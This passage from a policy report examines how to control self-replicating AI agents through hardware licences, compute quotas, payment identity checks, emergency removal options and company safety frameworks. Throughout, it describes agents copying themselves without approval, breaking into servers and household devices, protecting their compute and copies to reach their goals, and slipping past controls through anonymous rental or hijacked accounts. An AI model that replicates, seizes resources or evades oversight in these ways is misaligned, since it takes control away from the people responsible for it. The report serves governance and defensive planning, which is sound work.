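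An operator could use Sentry to enforce approval of new agents inside a data centre. Each approved agent would receive its own identity, and Sentry would let only agents with a valid identity send requests to the model. An unapproved copy of an approved agent could start but would get no output from the model. Checking fingerprints alone would not be enough, because an exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

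Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that what Sentry allows depends on the operator's policy. If that policy permits unlimited sub-agents, Sentry will allow them. Operators can still involve people in the decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so that users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a related design that requires human approval for every action that changes something and blocks outgoing connections by default.

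More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform, but Sentry is optional and needs supported hardware. Sentry loses control of an agent that copies itself to a server without that hardware.

A stricter proposal would build the control into AI chips. A chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid licence, a digitally signed file that expired after a set time or a set amount of work. The owner would have to get each new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. An AI copy running on a stolen chip would stop when the licence ran out, even if nobody knew where the chip was. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes a similar idea, hardware that enforces authorisation for autonomous systems, among the ways to keep a rogue AI containable.

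Such a licence would apply only to the chip, so a licensed chip could run unapproved agents as well as approved ones. Chips already in use would not need a licence. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down data centres in other countries by refusing to renew their licences. Governments that feared this would have a strong reason to buy chips without the control.

### Payments and agent identifiers

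A bank can stop an agent from paying for servers without knowing where the agent runs. When a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. This has been the rule since 2018, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). An agent can't truthfully claim to be any of these people, so it needs a human partner or a false identity.

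In November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's office for financial crime, proposed to relax the rule. Under the proposal, banks would not have to repeat the check each time an existing company customer opened another account. The changes concern company ownership, not AI agents, but they could make it slightly easier for an agent that already has access to a company's affairs to open more accounts.

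Once an account is open, a bank can see that a customer has paid a cloud company for ten servers, but not whether anyone approved the agents that run on them. An agent identifier, a digital credential like those in the Autonomy Under Law registry, would show who is responsible for an agent and which agent created it. Banks and cloud companies could then refuse any agent without an identifiable person responsible for it.

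An identifier is useful only if a copy of an AI system can't reuse the original's. The issuer could tie each credential to a secret key locked inside one machine, and a service could raise an alarm if the same credential appeared in two places at once. No such system is in general use. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a report on research priorities, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for agents. Cryptocurrency leaves a gap in any scheme based on payments, because an agent can create a wallet without identifying anyone.

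### Tying approval to a compute allocation

Large cloud companies often give new accounts little or no access to AI processors until the customer asks for more. The same system could enforce approval for each generation of agents, on the principle that an agent without approval gets no new quota. It might work like this:

1. A person starts an agent and gives it a quota of 20 chips for a week.
2. The agent divides the 20 chips among its sub-agents as it likes. This needs no further approval, because the total doesn't grow.
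3. If the agent wants another generation with computing power of its own, it sends a request that states the purpose, the number of chips and the expiry date.
4. A person approves or refuses the request through an account that the agent can't use.
5. The cloud company raises the quota only after approval, and lowers it again on the expiry date.

If a cloud customer has a quota of 20 chips and every agent needs a whole chip, no more than 20 agents can run at once without a decision to raise the quota. A population that started with one agent and doubled every three days would reach that limit in about 13 days and then stop growing. The cloud company's computers enforce the quota, so the agent can't get around it as it might get around a limit in its own software.

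This arrangement also means much less work for reviewers, because routine sub-agents share the existing quota and a person decides only when the total is about to grow. It would give the "assistance" in the Beijing statement a practical meaning, since the person would supply something the agent could not get for itself.

However, a quota limits computing power, not the number of agents. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second could support 40 agents at 50 tokens a second each, or 400 at five. If developers release a new model that needs half as much computing power, the same quota will support twice as many agents. A rule that required every new agent to be counted would therefore need identifiers as well.

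The quota must also belong to a responsible person, not an account. Someone who opened accounts with five cloud companies and received 20 chips from each would have 100, and no company would know the total. The companies have no shared system for adding up a customer's use, and creating one would raise the same privacy objections as the American customer-identification rule.

### Machines outside these controls

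Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer intervene, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. *Beyond Training* reports an argument that capable, efficient open-weight models make controls on computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer have to run the best models at a handful of cloud companies. The review concludes that controls through these companies are necessary but not sufficient.

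The controls are still stronger against large open-weight models than against small ones. Few people have 19 H100 chips at home, so an agent would probably need a data centre to run GLM-5.2 at a useful speed.

An agent could also break into a customer's cloud account. The cloud company would see a verified customer with a good payment record starting to use more processors. Identity checks don't help here, but quotas limit the intruder to what the company allows that customer. The customer may also notice a higher bill.

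Anonymous rental is harder to prevent, because an agent needs only one company that doesn't check its customers' identities. A law in one country might move these rentals to another, unless it also covered foreign companies that used the first country's chips, as the American chip-access rule does. Rental controls also miss privately owned servers, because their owners don't need a cloud account.

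The controls on data centres do not cover household devices, which Anthropic's tests suggest could run small models very slowly. The owner of a television box may never check what it is doing. The main defence is to make the devices harder to break into, as Anthropic recommended, according to The Straits Times.

### Whether self-sustaining agents are inevitable

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that agents that support themselves financially and answer to nobody will arrive whatever governments do. Many of the abilities they need, such as working for long periods and adapting to new circumstances, also make agents commercially useful. Other abilities they need will probably come with greater intelligence. An agent with a long-term objective has reason to protect its money, computing power and copies, even if it has no feelings or wish to live, because losing them would prevent it from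 reaching that objective.

Ball doesn't expect alignment to prevent this, because the methods are unreliable and nobody can impose them on every AI company worldwide. Ball therefore concludes that no regulation, including a ban on open-weight models, will solve the problem, and even finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models to defend themselves.

Controls on computing power can affect how many self-sustaining agents there are and how capable they are, even though someone will almost certainly run one eventually. The agent in the earlier example earned $200 a week and cost a dollar an hour to run, so it would break even at $1.19 an hour. If identity checks drove it to anonymous suppliers that charged 20% more than ordinary ones, it would pay $1.20 an hour and lose money. It could switch to a smaller model, but it would then probably be worse at earning, hiding and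 breaking into other machines.

Ball's own emphasis on running costs supports much of this reply. Ball also thinks laws and institutions will influence whether agents turn to honest work or crime. The disagreement is mainly about whether preventing only some agents is worth the burden of regulation. Computer viruses were probably inevitable too, but security updates still greatly reduce how many machines they infect.

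The reply has two weaknesses. Running costs fall as models and chips improve, and if the cost of a given level of ability halved every year, the drop would cancel out a 20% surcharge in about three months. Higher prices also don't affect an agent that steals its computing power. Regulators would therefore have to keep tightening the controls, and security would have to improve too.

Ball's case for open-weight models is less convincing as an answer to replication. Defenders could use them to find weaknesses and detect intruders, but escaped agents could also run on them after a closed model's developer had cut them off. Which effect is larger depends on whether defenders can use the models faster than agents can, and Ball offers no evidence on that.

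### Removing copies after they have spread

If the controls fail, people will have to find and remove the copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme ways to do this. The paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

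An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space might damage the computers running the AI. But buildings would shield many of these computers, the pulse could cripple power grids, and other countries might take it for a nuclear attack. Shutting down the internet might slow the AI's spread, but the internet has no central switch and many essential services depend on it. A shutdown would also leave existing copies in place, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

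The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI tools. One kind would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but highly speculative. Their main advantage is that defenders could run them on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

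However, a tool that was free enough to defeat a capable AI might also be hard to control. It too would be an AI system that copied itself onto other people's machines. A government could approve its release in advance, but if the tool then spread without human help, it would still cross the Beijing red line.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries beforehand. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better when the authorities know where the AI is running. Good customer records would therefore be useful even if prevention failed, because they could help the authorities find the right machines.

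Gruetzemacher divides the response into containing the AI and then removing the threat. Containment means denying the AI what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. People must remove the threat before they restore these services, because the AI may have left dormant copies that can start again. If containment eliminated 99.9% of 10,000 copies, the remaining ten, doubling every three days, would number 10,000 again about a month after the services resumed.

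The right response also depends on the cause. If agents have run out of control by accident, for example by competing for computing power faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Companies could install these now, and breaking the link between the agents may be enough to stop them. An AI that resists needs deliberate, escalating measures, because it will adapt to whatever people do.

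Deciding when to act may be as hard as deciding what to do. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if an AI gains enough resources before anyone detects it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

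## What laws and company policies require

No binding law in the European Union, the United States or China appears to require human approval before one AI system creates another. The closest laws require large developers to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but let them decide what their AI systems may create.

| Text | Whom it covers | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
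| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Voluntary | Follow a written safety framework, go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report certain incidents |
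| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Voluntary | Monitor models, use outside auditors, involve the board |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary | Choose points at which a person must approve an agent's actions |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Developers, service providers and users | Guidance | Prepare for risks that include self-replication |

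### The European Union

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists possible systemic risks, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". But a recital only explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty of its own.

The Act's articles place the duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the largest models. According to Recital 114, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, these providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first putting them on the market, and reduce the risks they find. A provider that discovers its model can copy itself could therefore add safeguards and release it, without anyone having to approve copies the model made later.

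The emphasis on market release also fits successor models badly, because the duties apply less clearly while a company uses a new model only internally.

The safety chapter of the code of practice describes ways to manage systemic risks, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to a Commission page reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists self-replication among the abilities to consider. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a form of human approval for a successor model, but the company that wants to build the model makes that judgement itself.

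The EU AI Act was not written with sub-agents in mind. Before the latest parts of the Act were due to apply in August 2026, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary at this stage". The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring require people to oversee a system while it works, but they do not require approval for each agent it starts.

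### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), these companies must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This duty matters for successor models because companies build them internally, but a company can meet it without promising that a person will approve each one.

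Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An escaped copy that injured nobody would count only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore have no record of a copy that merely went unnoticed for a month.

SB 53 could make an approval rule binding, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote in its framework that a named person must approve every successor model before training, the law would require it to follow that rule. The company could later drop the rule, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

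Companies can limit what this duty covers by choosing what to put in the framework. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a document separate from its main safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, SB 53 adds little legal force to Anthropic's promises about how it uses Claude to build the next Claude.

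New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also does not require human approval before an AI system creates another.

### Voluntary agreements and guidance

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its four layers are internal company controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court.

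Under the accord, companies should keep their models from breaking into computer systems they weren't meant to enter, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A model that broke into someone else's server to copy itself there would violate this. The accord has no rule on sub-agents or successor models, and it sets no common method for the auditors to use. It also doesn't cover some important companies. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, though Microsoft's register alone holds more than 50 million agents.

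Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, comes closer to per-generation authorisation. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's next action, especially if the action is high-stakes or hard to reverse. An organisation could make the creation of a new agent one of these checkpoints, but the framework does not require it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists self-replication among the ways AI might one day escape human control. Like Recital 110, it identifies the danger but doesn't require anyone to get approval.

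The American government's main guidance on AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary too. It recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system and be able to shut it down. An article in National Law Review argues that such guidance assumes a human will be making decisions at a point where intervention still matters, which becomes less likely as AI systems make more of the decisions about their successors. The article suggests that firms should require "documented human approval before allowing a model to modify itself or build its successor".

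The Beijing scientists proposed almost the same rule, but the article presents it as good business practice. The rest of the article's scheme comes from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated trading. A senior person would be responsible for each highly autonomous system and have the authority to pause it. This would at least establish who gives the approval, which the Beijing statement did not specify.

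### Why companies stopped treating replication as a threshold

The large developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In 2023 and 2024, all three companies below included replication among their thresholds. All three later removed it or gave it a smaller role, and their frameworks now focus on AI that speeds up AI research.

| Company | Replication in the first framework | What changed | Threshold related to successor models |
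|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: triggered stricter safeguards | October 2024: became a "checkpoint" for further testing | Automated research and development |
| OpenAI | 2023: part of a tracked category called model autonomy | April 2025: became a research topic without a formal threshold | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself | February 2025: removed as a separate level | Machine learning research and development |

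According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had used replication as a threshold partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It then concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not justify the stricter safeguards. The version in force since July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for replication.

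OpenAI gave a different reason for its 2025 revision. It reserved formal thresholds for dangers that met certain criteria, such as being measurable and severe, and judged that replication did not yet meet them all. METR, whose early work helped make testing for replication standard, also gave its own replication threshold lower priority. It still considered replication possible, since its 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs.

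Tests in 2026 produced far more striking results than any available when the companies made these changes. Palisade Research, the group behind Air and colleagues' experiment, built a simulator that extrapolates from the success rates and copying times measured in that experiment. Live in the Future reports that Claude Opus 4.6 would produce up to 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. At that rate, the number of replicas would double about every 53 minutes. Palisade stresses that this is a theoretical upper bound. The harness in the experiment approved the agents' commands automatically, and the target machines had suitable processors and no intrusion-prevention system.

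The original threshold was low, which weakens the case that the companies dropped it just before they needed it. The autonomy benchmark that Anthropic (2026) describes in its history of the policy consisted of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. GPT-5 had already reached the bottom of that range in 2025, but this was far short of what *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes as necessary for replication. A threshold at the old level would probably have triggered expensive safeguards for models that still could not survive on their own.

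The research also continued after Anthropic dropped the threshold, and Anthropic itself published the study of television boxes. A company's threshold applies only to its own models, so no change to Anthropic's policy would have restricted GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that directed the spread in that study.

The drawback is that no threshold now forces a decision about replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warned in 2025 that the remaining barriers to replication could fall within a few model generations, perhaps before adequate safeguards existed. If that happens, a company with a replication threshold would have to respond as it had announced beforehand. Under Anthropic's current policy, an unauthorised copy would matter mainly as evidence for the misalignment threshold, which covers sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A higher replication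 threshold, reached when a model can survive and spread against real defences, would meet Anthropic's objection to the old one while still committing the company to a response in advance.

### Company positions on successor models

OpenAI proposed shared international safety standards for frontier AI in September 2026. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा* (2026), OpenAI believes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not yet possible and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. OpenAI is concerned that people could lose practical control over AI development if they can no longer follow the research they are supposed to supervise.

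This position restricts only full autonomy, so AI systems can do a growing share of the work as long as people remain involved. It also depends on someone deciding what counts as safe. OpenAI wants technical standards that build on the work of national AI safety institutes, but there is no broad agreement on them yet. There may be little time to write them, because OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

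#### The threshold Anthropic has met

Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing on 2 November 2026 that it might be about to reach its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports. Eight days later, it announced in another filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) describes this as activating part of the company's safety policy. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

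Either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and that automated research is a plausible cause.

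Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose a normal year multiplies effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, by nine. A year at double speed would then multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not by 18.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second route so that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This makes sense for detecting a runaway process, but it means the threshold doesn't measure how much of the work people still do. Anthropic could give most of its research to Claude without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress did not speed up and Claude could not yet replace the whole research staff.

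METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to tell by how much.

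#### What Anthropic must do next

Under Anthropic's policy, the main consequence of a model crossing the threshold is outside review. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model that crosses the threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see an almost complete version. The reviewer has about 30 days to comment and may publish disagreements, but cannot block a model. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop or to get outside permission when a model crosses the threshold.

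Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. Clymer and colleagues recommended a similar safeguard, the ability to notice when agents misuse a company's computing power. Anthropic describes such goals as targets and says it will publicly grade itself against them.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay its models only when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Neither condition holds in a close race between companies with uneven safety, which is roughly the present situation, though Anthropic is still free to pause.

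Under Anthropic's policy, people approve each major step in developing and deploying successor models. A designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the assessment of the model's risks is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve it. The quality of these decisions depends on how well those people understand evidence that Claude may have helped to produce. In February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its earlier research threshold, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it liked.

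Anthropic's older policies were stricter on paper, and included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such competitive constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

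Anthropic may yet adopt something closer to the proposed rule. In the 2 November filing, it said it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. It also said it was considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of developing its frontier models.

#### A waiting period between generations

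On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of limit, a waiting period, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that helps develop upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

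A 14-day wait makes little difference now, because a new frontier model takes months to build and older models can keep working in the meantime. It would matter more if AI systems could build successors very quickly. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four.

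A waiting period is easier to check than the quality of an approval, since an auditor needs only two dates and a record of what the model did between them. But it gives people time to review the model without requiring them to do so. A stronger rule would combine the two, ending the wait only when a named person had reviewed the new model and agreed to its use in research.

Amodei also wants legislation that would go further than any current law. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the proposals, which would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risks were unacceptable. Regulators would therefore have a veto over successor models, but companies would not need their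 approval and could go ahead unless they objected. The proposals would not cover sub-agents.

### Liability after something goes wrong

Without a duty to seek permission, the law mostly acts after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including one on Hugging Face in July. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety.

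The case will test whether a developer is responsible for what a large group of agents does when nobody is monitoring them. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to track and limit their agents, whether or not a statute requires it. The case does not concern replication, because OpenAI's staff launched the agents.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a company can't defend itself by saying that an agent's behaviour was unpredictable. In negligence law, a defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. Now that several companies have reported agents exceeding their instructions, a court could find it foreseeable that an agent might create other agents without permission. A company that had not limited sub-agents would then have to explain why it hadn't taken such an easy precaution.

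Some lawyers would go further and make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats this as an open question and warns that companies might stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability for an agent's descendants would be particularly hard to insure because the insurer would need to know how many there could be, so a mandate with a firm limit on their number would help.

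Liability works only if there is somebody to sue and enough evidence to connect them to the damage. A company that runs its own agents can be held liable. But if copies of an open-weight model are running on hijacked devices, victims may have nobody to sue, because anyone could have downloaded the model.
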